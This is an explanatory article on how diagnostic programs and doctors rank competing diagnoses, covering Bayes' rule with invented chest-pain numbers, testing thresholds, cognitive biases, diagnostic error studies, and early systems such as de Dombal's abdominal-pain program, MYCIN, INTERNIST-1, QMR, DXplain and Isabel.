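# Diagnostic AI in medicine: how it ranks competing diagnoses, how the ranking fails, and what catches the failures

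## How is one diagnosis chosen over another?

Diagnostic AI is software that proposes which disease best explains a patient's symptoms. Researchers have written such programs since the 1950s, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do better than generalist physicians on many written cases. Doctors and programs both have to rank the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms and examination findings, and the ranked list is called the *differential diagnosis*. Neither can tell from chest pain alone whether the cause is a strained muscle, pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that travels to the lungs and blocks an artery there.

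Medical textbooks describe the findings each disease causes, such as the fever, cough and shadow on the chest X-ray caused by pneumonia. To make a diagnosis, a doctor has to reason from the findings back to the disease. Because many diseases share findings, the doctor can't deduce the cause of a fever and has to look for the explanation that fits best. The US National Academy of Medicine also treats a diagnosis as an explanation. It defines diagnostic error as a failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation" of the patient's problem or to communicate it to the patient, as quoted in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025).

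How likely a diagnosis is depends on how strongly the disease predicts the findings and how common the disease is. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two. A rare disease that predicts every symptom can still be less likely than a common one that predicts most of them.

### Bayes' rule and a patient with chest pain

The *prior probability* of a disease is how likely it is before the doctor takes a finding into account, and the *posterior probability* is how likely it is afterwards. The likelihood of a finding is how often it occurs in people who have the disease. For diseases D₁ to Dₙ and a finding F, the rule is:

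P(Dᵢ | F) = P(F | Dᵢ) × P(Dᵢ) ÷ [P(F | D₁) × P(D₁) + … + P(F | Dₙ) × P(Dₙ)]

The formula multiplies each disease's prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100%. The table applies this to a patient with chest pain who has a fast pulse and then a clear chest X-ray. All the numbers in it are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Muscle strain | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
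|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Likelihood of a fast pulse | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Probability after the fast pulse | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Likelihood of a clear X-ray | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Probability after the clear X-ray | 56% | 10% | 34% |

For the pulse, the three products are 0.07, 0.08 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 0.20, gives 35%, 40% and 25%. Pneumonia now leads at 40%, although it started far behind. But the X-ray shows no shadow, which pneumonia usually leaves. This counts heavily against pneumonia, and strain leads again.

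The probability of an embolism rises from 25% to 34% because pneumonia's probability falls by 30 percentage points, which are split between the other two diagnoses. The embolism's probability rises even though a clear X-ray is slightly less common with an embolism than with a strain.

Doctors often work with odds instead, which compare the probability that a patient has a disease with the probability that they don't. The rule then becomes posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more often a finding occurs with the disease than without it. The embolism starts at odds of 1 to 9. A fast pulse occurs in 50% of patients with an embolism and in about 17% of the others, a ratio of 3. The odds therefore become 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, as before.

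That 17% is an average over strain and pneumonia, weighted by how likely each is, so the likelihood ratio changes when their relative probabilities change. Before the pulse is known, a clear X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 1.04 for embolism, which barely changes the probability of embolism. Once a fast pulse has made pneumonia likely, the same X-ray has a ratio of about 1.5. This is one reason ranking several diseases is harder than answering a separate yes-or-no question about each.

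The calculation also makes assumptions that don't hold for real patients. It treats the pulse and the X-ray as independent of each other within each disease, though a pneumonia bad enough to speed up the pulse is probably also easier to see on the X-ray. It assumes that the patient has exactly one of the three diseases. It also gives any disease missing from the list, such as a heart attack, a probability of zero, which no later finding can raise.

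### When the likeliest disease is harmless

Ranked by probability, the strain comes first at 56%, but it will heal without treatment. The embolism, at 34%, can kill. Doctors call such a disease a *must-not-miss diagnosis*, meaning one they have to rule out even when it is unlikely. Suppose an untreated strain causes the patient 1 unit of harm, untreated pneumonia 10 and an untreated embolism 20. Multiplying each harm by its probability gives expected harms of 0.6, 1.0 and 6.8, which puts the embolism first and the strain last.

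The usual scores for diagnostic programs measure the ranking by probability. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the correct disease ranks first, and *top-k accuracy* is how often it appears among the first k. If this patient does have an embolism, the list fails on top-1 but passes on top-2. Neither score depends on whether anyone ordered a scan. *Calibration* is a separate measure of how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. The 34% is well calibrated if about 34 of every 100 patients given that probability turn out to have an embolism.

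Suppose a scan detects 90% of embolisms (its sensitivity) and comes back negative in 95% of patients without one (its specificity). A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 and raises the probability of embolism from 34% to about 90%. A negative result has a ratio of about 0.1 and lowers the probability from 34% to about 5%.

Whether the scan is worth its cost is a question that Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), answered with two probabilities. Below the *testing threshold* the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the *test-treatment threshold* the doctor should treat without testing. Only between the two does the test earn its place. Both thresholds follow from comparing what each course of action gains on average. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, H the harm of treating one who does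 not, and T the cost of the test itself, in risk, delay and money:

- testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + T] ÷ [sensitivity × B + (1 − specificity) × H]
- test-treatment threshold = [specificity × H − T] ÷ [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

Suppose B is 20 units, as above, and H is 2, since blood thinners, the treatment for an embolism, can cause bleeding. Suppose also that the scan's burden is 0.2. The thresholds are then 1.7% and 44%, so the patient should have the scan at 34%. The same was true at 10%, before anyone had measured the pulse.

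If no scan is available, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above a single threshold, H ÷ (B + H), or 9%. A positive scan puts the patient far above that threshold and a negative one puts the patient below it, so the result changes what the doctor does. Some tests don't change the decision. In an example from a National Academies text on exercise testing, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. Many physicians would treat the patient either way and skip the test. In the chest-pain example, the probability of disease after a negative scan is 5%, which is still above the testing threshold, so a second test with different weaknesses could be worth ordering.

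Clinicians do use such thresholds for embolism. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, the protocol of a randomised trial, reports a testing threshold of 1.8% for the D-dimer blood test, calculated by Pauker and Kassirer's method. Below that probability of embolism, a CT scan prompted by a positive blood test would do more harm than good on average. Under the PERC rule, low-risk patients who meet eight criteria can skip the blood test. In the study that introduced the rule, 1.4% of these patients had an embolism. One criterion is a pulse under 100 beats a minute, so the patient in the example would probably not qualify.

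The model has known gaps. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the original version did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences, and that it often does not apply when the definition of a disease includes its outcomes. Many tests also return a graded value instead of a positive or negative. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) shows that ignoring the gradation produces thresholds that call for too little testing.

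### Four errors of reasoning

*Anchoring* means giving an early diagnosis or suggestion too much weight when later evidence counts against it. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* describes this in terms of Bayes' rule as a posterior that stays too close to a starting value. Suppose a front-desk note reads "pulled muscle". After the fast pulse, the probability of strain should fall from 70% to 35%. An anchored doctor might lower it only to 60% and leave the probability of embolism almost unchanged.

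*Premature closure* is committing to a diagnosis before gathering enough information. After the pulse reading, pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis, at 40%. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics at that point without ordering an X-ray has settled on a disease the patient probably does not have.

*Search satisficing* means no longer looking for information once one plausible explanation is found. For example, a doctor presses on a patient's chest, finds a sore muscle and never takes the pulse. The doctor may still consider muscle strain a provisional diagnosis, but is no longer gathering evidence that could change the ranking.

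In *confirmation bias*, the doctor keeps looking for evidence but favours one hypothesis. The doctor asks whether the patient has lifted anything heavy and puts the fast pulse down to nerves, in effect giving the pulse a likelihood ratio of 1 when it should be 3. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) places anchoring in the first weighing of information and confirmation bias in the later search for and interpretation of evidence. Both can lead to the same wrong diagnosis, and the same chart may fit either.

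*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case similar to the invented one. Doctors had paused a blood thinner before a procedure in a patient with a history of extensive clots. Three days later the patient felt a sharp chest pain on breathing in, and oxygen levels dropped. The doctors suspected pneumonia, but the chest X-ray showed none, and they decided to watch and wait. Later that day the patient fainted, and a CT scan found clots in both lungs. By the arithmetic above, the clear X-ray had made an embolism more likely.

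Anchoring also shows up in the records of whole hospital systems. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Before the doctor comes, a nurse at *triage*, the step that decides how urgently a patient needs care, enters a reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits that entry mentioned heart failure. Doctors tested 8.8% of these patients for embolism, against 13.4% of the others, after adjustment for risk factors and for differences between doctors. The tests they did order came about 15 minutes later. Yet embolism was diagnosed within 30 days about equally often in both groups, in 1.2% and 1.1%. The mention of heart failure seems to have been almost no help in predicting embolism, but it was associated with a third fewer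 tests.

The labels were not random, however. Labeled patients tended to have more severe heart failure and fewer recorded risk factors for clots, and the nurse may have known things that the record leaves out. Ly and colleagues also acknowledge that patients who blame their heart for their symptoms may tell the doctor so directly, in which case the note only repeats what the doctor heard anyway.

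### How often diagnosis goes wrong

Estimates of how often diagnostic errors occur depend on where researchers look and how closely. Zwaan, de Bruijne and Wagner (2010), in *Patient record review of the incidence, consequences, and causes*, searched the charts of Dutch hospital patients for warning signs and found errors in about one patient in 250. Later reviews found far more. In a study discussed by Newman-Toker, Dalal and colleagues closely read 675 of 9,147 general medical cases at one Boston hospital. They picked more of the charts where an error was likely, then corrected for this in the statistics. They estimated that 7.2% of patients suffered a harmful diagnostic error and 1.1% suffered severe harm.

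Marx and colleagues put the records of five Swiss hospitals in random order, without such a selection, and had two internists review each record until they had found at least 50 patients with an error. Of the 347 patients reviewed, 52 (15%) had an error, and 43 of those came to some harm. An American team looked only at patients at 29 academic hospitals who had died or gone to intensive care. It found errors in 23% of nearly 2,500 records and harm in 18%, according to Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024). Because these were the sickest patients, the rates do not apply to hospital patients in general.

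Chart review probably misses a great deal, since a doctor who never thought of a disease leaves no note about it. Newman-Toker cites two studies at the same pair of hospitals, one that followed up emergency patients by telephone and one that searched old charts. The telephone study found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events. National totals depend on more estimates. Newman-Toker's team multiplied the number of Americans who get each dangerous disease by published error and harm rates to estimate about 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year, with a range from 598,000 to just over a million. A widely cited figure of 7.4 million misdiagnosed emergency patients a year is weaker. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that it extrapolates from four small studies outside the United States.

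Error rates also vary widely between diseases and between presentations of the same disease. Newman-Toker reports that doctors misdiagnose 1% to 2% of heart attacks, after years of work on chest-pain protocols and tests. They miss strokes that begin with dizziness about 14 times as often as strokes that begin with limb weakness. Dizziness has many harmless causes, so it raises the probability of a stroke much less than limb weakness does.

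The classic analysis of causes, *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), covers 100 errors collected from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Faulty reasoning contributed to 74% of the cases and system faults, such as poor communication, to 65%, with nearly six contributing factors per case. Premature closure was the most common single cause. In the Swiss cases, reviewers judged that doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or never in 77%, had ordered necessary tests late or never in 60%, and had given a competing diagnosis too much weight in half. Both sets of percentages cover only patients whose diagnosis had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often a doctor settles on a diagnosis early and is right.

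### An experiment with misleading details

An experiment can get around this, because the researchers decide who sees the misleading information. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates twelve *vignettes*, written patient cases for teaching or testing. Each was based on a real patient with a confirmed diagnosis. Some versions included a detail that pointed strongly to the wrong disease, either near the start or at the end. For instance, the history of one patient with cirrhosis of the liver mentioned an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. Every student saw four cases without such a detail, four with it early and four with it late. History, examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens so the researchers could time the reading.

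A correct diagnosis scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5. The students averaged 0.27 on the clean cases, 0.11 when the misleading detail came early and 0.17 when it came late. The difference between early and late was not statistically significant. Wrong answers that matched the misleading detail, such as a return of the prostate cancer, rose from 0.13 per case to 0.33 when the detail came early and 0.30 when it came late, so general confusion does not fully explain the lower scores.

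If the detail had made two hypotheses compete, the students should have read more slowly. When the detail came early, they instead read about 11% faster per word, as one would expect of people who think they already know the answer. When it came late, their reading speed did not change significantly but their accuracy still fell, so skimming cannot be the whole explanation. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that faster reading would also fit confirmation bias. They had also told the students to work as quickly as possible and that first impressions are often correct, which may explain some of the faster reading.

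Doctors in training also do worse on cases of this kind, and *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* has since compared them with a language model.

### Bias, hindsight and missing knowledge

Many diagnosticians distrust the vocabulary of bias. A reviewer who knows that the patient had an embolism can find the point in the chart where someone should have thought of it, and calling the miss "premature closure" then adds little beyond saying that the diagnosis was wrong. The evidence partly supports them. Martínez and Martínez cite an experiment by Zwaan and colleagues in which even experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case showed. Reviewers also agree only moderately on whether an error occurred at all. In the Swiss study, the two reviewers disagreed on 48 of the 347 patients, and after discussion they classified 32 of those as errors. They read each chart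 in chronological order, which helps limit hindsight, but they still knew that they were looking for mistakes.

*Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, a prospective study, used physicians' own explanations of their mistakes, and premature closure was again among the most common categories. Physicians explaining their own errors have hindsight too. Al Essa's study of students does not depend on recollection, and it shows that a misleading detail by itself produces wrong diagnoses.

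The other half of the objection is that doctors err because they do not know enough. Graber and colleagues found faulty knowledge to be uncommon, but they worked from records and, where possible, interviews, which are a poor way to discover what a doctor did not know. Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, measured knowledge beforehand. They tested 68 Dutch residents (doctors in specialist training) on the findings that separate six diseases from their look-alikes. A week later they gave them six cases, half of which contained an early misleading detail. Residents who knew more were misled less often by these details, but did no better on the other cases.

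In Bayesian terms, these residents knew which findings have a likelihood ratio far from 1 between two similar diseases. For the chest-pain patient, that means knowing that a clear X-ray counts strongly against pneumonia but hardly at all against an embolism, and not just that both cause chest pain and a fast pulse. Unlike the students, the residents took longer over the misleading cases and felt less sure of their answers. But the better-informed residents took no more time than the other residents, so slowing down does not explain why they did better.

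Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria (2020) had earlier tried the idea as a remedy in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, a randomised experiment with 91 residents in Brazil. It aimed to refine the residents' knowledge of related diseases instead of their reasoning habits. Al Essa and colleagues count it among the studies in which bias had no effect on doctors who knew enough. Their own students averaged 0.27 even with nothing to mislead them, so bias wasn't needed to explain most of the students' mistakes. However, the evidence for the role of knowledge comes largely from one circle of researchers, since Mamede, Schmidt and Zwaan worked on both the Dutch and the Emirati experiments. Both experiments also used written cases.

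## How did earlier programs rank diseases?

In 1959 Robert Ledley, a dentist who had moved into computing, and the radiologist Lee Lusted published "Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis" in *Science*, an early plan for computer diagnosis. The paper starts with logic. Two diseases and two findings, each either present or absent, make 16 combinations. If the first disease always causes the first finding, four of the combinations cannot occur, and a patient without that finding cannot have that disease. Logic rarely leaves only one diagnosis, so Ledley and Lusted used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each remaining one. They then chose a treatment by combining the probabilities with the value of each outcome, much as the embolism ranked above the muscle strain by expected harm in the earlier example.

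A program that uses Bayes' rule needs figures for how often each finding occurs in each disease, and few existed. Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds in England, set out to collect them for a single problem, abdominal pain that had begun within the past week.

### Bayes' rule and the painful abdomen

De Dombal's program compared seven explanations: appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, bowel obstruction, pancreatitis, a perforated ulcer, diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no cause. His team took the probabilities from the records of real patients. Hasman's later commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, reports that the program did significantly worse when the team used clinicians' own estimates instead. The team also checked the data form and dropped any item that different doctors understood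 differently.

During 1971 the team ran the program on 304 emergency patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds, using the findings that a registrar (a surgeon in the middle of training) recorded on first seeing each patient. The surgeons did not see the output while treating the patients, an arrangement researchers now call a *silent trial*. The program's top diagnosis matched the final one in 279 patients (91.8%). The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%), often with the advantage of examining the patient some hours later, when the signs were clearer. Senior clinicians mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis 27 times, and the program did so 6 times. The program also recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis.

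The program multiplied the likelihoods of the findings together as if they were independent within each disease. Of the Leeds patients, 85 had appendicitis and 149 had non-specific pain, so if only these two diagnoses are possible, the starting probability of appendicitis is 36%. Suppose that tenderness in the lower right abdomen is four times as common with appendicitis as with non-specific pain (an invented figure). Finding it raises the probability to 70%. Now suppose that the muscles there also tense up, in exactly the same patients. The second finding adds no information, but the program multiplies by four again and reports 90%. Double counting may leave the order of the diagnoses unchanged and still make their probabilities poorly calibrated. It can also reverse the order, when one disease has many overlapping findings and another has a few separate ones.

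Statisticians knew that assuming independence was a problem. Crichton, Fryer and Spicer (1987), in *Some points on the use of 'independent Bayes'*, outlined the difficulties for abdominal pain in particular, and Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence*, estimated the probabilities from hospital records without the assumption. But removing it altogether takes far more data. With 20 yes-or-no findings, the number of likelihoods needed for each disease rises from 20 to more than a million if any combination of findings can matter.

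### What happened in other hospitals

Adams, Chan and colleagues installed the program in eight British centres and reported the results in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986). By then it drew on data from 6,000 patients from 13 countries. Its top diagnosis was right in 3,911 (68%) of the 5,739 cases where doctors or research assistants ran it and the final diagnosis was known. These cases exclude patients whose diagnosis the doctor thought obvious; including them raises accuracy to just over 70%.

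Adams and colleagues attributed the drop from 92% to the examining doctors, who were registrars in the original trial and more junior in the new one. The mix of patients had also changed. Before the program arrived, the new hospitals recorded 479 inflamed appendices and 2,793 cases of non-specific pain, a ratio of about 1 to 6. In the 1971 trial, the ratio was closer to 1 to 2. With the new ratio, the probability of appendicitis for the tender abdomen in the example falls from 70% to 41%, and non-specific pain ranks first. A program that kept the old priors would still rank appendicitis first, even if all its likelihoods were correct.

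Hasman describes the same difficulty. Family doctors send different kinds of patients to different hospitals, so the priors differ. Doctors in different places also understood the terms on the form differently, which changes the likelihoods, and Hasman warned that this could make the program dangerous. Clinicians needed training before they could use it well.

In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) reported the poorest results, from a test of the program on 6,962 cases at three hospitals in Scotland. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while clinicians were right in 65% throughout. Sutton concluded that programs of this kind had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

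Yet the doctors in the eight-centre study improved. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, which could easily be chance. The study compared earlier patients with later ones, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed.

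Much of the gain came from structured forms and feedback rather than the computer's ranking. In four of the centres, Adams and colleagues gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. A structured paper form, without the computer, raised initial accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%. Adding the computer raised it to 64.8%. When doctors had the form, the computer and feedback on their own results, every hospital averaged at least 68%. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) had already found that accuracy in the Leeds emergency department, initially 40% for surgical disorders, rose after clinicians began using a structured sheet and getting regular feedback.

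The improvement could also disappear after a trial ended. In a second Leeds trial, with 552 patients, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks found the program right in 91.5% of cases and the senior clinician in 81.2%. The share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial, then rose back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. These results conflict less with Sutton's than they first seem to, because a program can be less accurate than the doctors and still help them by making them ask about everything on the form and then find out whether they were right.

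### MYCIN's rules and certainty factors

Most researchers in medical artificial intelligence turned away from Bayes' rule. According to Charniak's *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis* (1983), they usually argued that the full method needs an impossible number of probabilities, and that the only way to avoid this is to assume an absurd degree of independence.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that Shortliffe's team first tried to treat the program's weights as probabilities but gradually gave that up. Instead, they wrote about 600 rules with specialists. Under one rule from a simplified teaching version, if bacteria from the blood of a patient with serious burns are rod-shaped and test negative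 on the Gram stain, there is weak evidence, with a strength of 0.4, that they are *Pseudomonas*.

MYCIN used these rules by *backward chaining*, which means working from a possible conclusion back to the facts that would support it. To identify the organism, the program collected every rule with a conclusion about its identity. The burn rule requires the shape of the bacteria, so MYCIN looked for other rules that could establish the shape and asked the doctor if there were none. The doctor therefore had to answer only questions that could affect the conclusion. MYCIN also tried every rule that bore on a hypothesis, even after one succeeded, which protected it against search satisficing as long as it had the relevant rules.

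The strength of a rule is its *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Lacher, in *Stanford Certainty Factor Algebra*, works through a case in which two rules support the same conclusion. One has a strength of 0.5 and requires two facts, which are certain to degrees 1.0 and 0.8. A rule that needs both facts takes the lower figure, so it contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The other has a strength of 0.7 and needs only one of two facts, with certainties of 0.9 and 0.7. It takes the higher figure and contributes 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The combined certainty is:

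0.4 + 0.63 − (0.4 × 0.63) = 0.778

Each new piece of support closes part of the remaining distance to 1, and the order makes no difference. If a third rule counted against the conclusion with a strength of −0.5, a later version of the formula would give (0.778 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or about 0.56.

Certainty factors can put diseases in a different order from probabilities. MYCIN's developers defined the factor for supporting evidence as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, (posterior − prior) ÷ (1 − prior). Suppose a test raises one disease from 50% to 60% and another from 10% to 40%. The factors are 0.2 and 0.33. The less likely disease comes first because the evidence moved its probability further. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) examined how the scheme relates to ordinary probability theory and showed that much of it needs the independence assumptions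 its designers had hoped to avoid. When the developers altered the certainty factors in MYCIN's rules, its performance hardly changed, so most of its ability came from the content of the rules.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose a treatment for every case. Eight specialists from other institutions judged these choices, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had made them or that a computer was involved. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, with the best at 62.5%, and the student got 30%.

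The judges often disagreed. In one case four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected that choice because they wanted to add a second drug. The 65% therefore measures agreement among experts. It is also little evidence of how well MYCIN ranked organisms, since the judges rated prescriptions, and a drug that covers several organisms can be right when the first organism on the list is wrong. On a harder test, MYCIN's drugs covered the organism that proved responsible in all ten cases. Across all the prescribers, the drugs failed to cover it seven times, five of them in one patient with tuberculous meningitis. The clue in that case was a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission, and MYCIN had a rule for it.

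### INTERNIST-1's points and competitors

Both programs handled a narrow problem. At the University of Pittsburgh, the computer scientist Harry Pople and Jack Myers, a former head of the department of medicine, tried to cover all of internal medicine. Pople modelled their program, INTERNIST-1, on how Myers worked through cases, and Myers recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that colleagues nicknamed it "Jack in the box". After 15 person-years of work, it contained profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings.

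Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe three ratings. *Evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests a disease. *Frequency*, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. These two resemble a posterior probability and a likelihood, though the team set them by judgement after reading the literature. *Import*, from 1 to 5, belongs to the finding alone and is how much it needs explaining in any patient. The program turned each rating into points:

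| Rating | Finding present and explained by the disease (evoking strength) | Finding expected but absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has jaundice, fever and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, these findings have evoking strengths of 1, 0 and 2, which give 4 + 1 + 10 = 15 points. The patient has no history of alcoholism. That finding has a frequency of 4 in the profile, so its absence subtracts 15 points. The patient also has a swollen joint that the disease does not explain, which subtracts 10 points if its import is assumed to be 3. The total is 15 − 15 − 10 = −10. If the patient did have a history of alcoholism,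 its evoking strength of 2 would add 10 points, and the total would be 15. The profile lists recent drinking as a separate finding with the same ratings, so the program counts drinking twice.

A list sorted by score mixes diseases that explain different findings, so the program had to separate competitors of the top diagnosis from diseases the patient might have as well. It treated two diseases as competitors if the findings one left unexplained were a subset of those the other left unexplained. In that case, having both diseases would explain nothing more than having the better one alone. Suppose a patient has chest pain, a fast pulse and a swollen leg. An embolism explains all three and pneumonia explains only the pain and the pulse, so they compete. If the patient has a blistering rash instead of the swollen leg, an embolism leaves the rash unexplained, while shingles explains the rash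 and the pain but not the pulse. Neither set of unexplained findings contains the other, so the patient might have both diseases.

INTERNIST-1 accepted the top diagnosis, whatever its score, if it had no competitors or led the nearest one by at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 that a finding unique to one disease could give. With a lead of 46 to 89 points, the program asked about findings that strongly suggested the leader. If five or more diseases were within 45 points of the leader, it asked about findings common in those diseases, because the absence of such findings would eliminate some of them. If only two to four were in that range, it chose questions that would spread their scores apart. It moved from the history to the examination and then to laboratory tests as it ran out of useful questions. When none remained, it displayed the ranked list without choosing a diagnosis.

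After accepting a diagnosis, INTERNIST-1 removed every finding on that disease's profile and started again with the rest. Diseases linked to the accepted one got a bonus of 20 points times a frequency rating. The cycle ended when only unimportant findings remained. This let the program diagnose several diseases in one patient, but it could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it. The procedure effectively built in anchoring, and an early mistake also removed the findings that might have revealed it.

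### The test of 1982

Miller and colleagues tested the program on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 in which the program covered every major diagnosis, for a total of 43 diagnoses. They compared the program with the doctors who had treated the patients and with the experts who had discussed the cases in the journal. They counted a diagnosis as correct if it was stated outright or came first on a list of diagnoses still undecided.

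| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated outright | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, at the head of a list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 58% of the diagnoses, the treating doctors 65% and the discussants 81%. Leaving out the other 23 cases was reasonable for a test of the method, but a hospital could not sort its patients that way in advance. Miller and colleagues estimated that the program covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75%, a patient with three major diagnoses would have about a 42% chance of all three being covered.

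The most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case the program had accepted hepatic encephalopathy, the confusion that comes with liver failure, and used it to explain the patient's low blood potassium. Low potassium can bring on this confusion, so it needed its own explanation. The disease profile did not distinguish things that lead to a disease from things that result from it, so the program treated the low potassium as explained and did not search for its cause.

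Other faults came from what the program could not represent. It could not record when a finding appeared, so a symptom from years ago counted the same as one from that morning. It also had little knowledge of anatomy, and in one patient with something pressing on the stomach, it diagnosed liver cancer when the cause was an inflamed pancreas. It failed in two cases because it could not recognise severity.

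The program also compared only one group of competing diagnoses at a time. In a published example, it set aside 15 of the patient's findings, including sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain on breathing, while it compared two liver diseases. Miller and colleagues called this tunnel vision and judged the program not reliable enough for clinical use, though they added that it worked remarkably well for such a simple method.

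### QMR, DXplain and the 1994 comparison

Pople planned a successor, CADUCEUS, that would reason about causes. It would link findings to diseases through intermediate states, such as a disturbance in how the body handles bilirubin, the yellow pigment behind jaundice. High bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine would count once, as evidence of one disturbance. A disease could explain a finding only if the connecting state was present.

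In the mid-1980s, researchers at Pittsburgh introduced Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, a program for personal computers that doctors could actually use. It kept much of INTERNIST-1's data and many of its algorithms. With INTERNIST-1, the doctor typed in the facts and waited for an answer, an approach that Miller and his collaborators had come to call the "Greek Oracle". With QMR, the doctor could also consult the disease profiles directly. At Massachusetts General Hospital, Octo Barnett and colleagues built DXplain, which used rough probabilities linking findings to about 2,000 diseases and showed the reasons for each disease it listed.

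Berner and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, compared QMR and DXplain with two other programs, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients, and the researchers entered each case in the vocabulary the program required. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program, and none was best on every measure. On average, the experts considered only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses a program listed relevant. The programs left out more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists, but each also added about two per case that the experts had not thought of and accepted as relevant when they saw them.

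A doctor using one of these programs got a long list of diagnoses, most of little use, with a couple of good reminders. The list could help someone who had overlooked a disease, if they could tell which entries deserved attention. Researchers have since used some of these cases to test language models.

### Isabel and the symptom checkers

Isabel, a British program from the early 2000s, is named after a girl whose doctors missed a dangerous infection that followed chickenpox. Doctors typed in findings in ordinary words instead of a fixed vocabulary. The software matched the findings statistically against the text of medical books and articles, so nobody had to assign evoking strengths by hand.

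Mark Graber, who led the study of 100 diagnostic errors described earlier, and Ashlei Mathew tested Isabel on 50 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Performance of a Web-Based Clinical Diagnosis Support System for Internists* (2008) reports that Isabel's suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 48 cases (96%) when the researchers entered the key findings themselves, but in only 37 when they pasted in the whole case history. Choosing the key findings is already part of diagnosis, so the 96% is partly due to the researchers' own judgment. The test also counted a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, which is a much easier standard than ranking it first.

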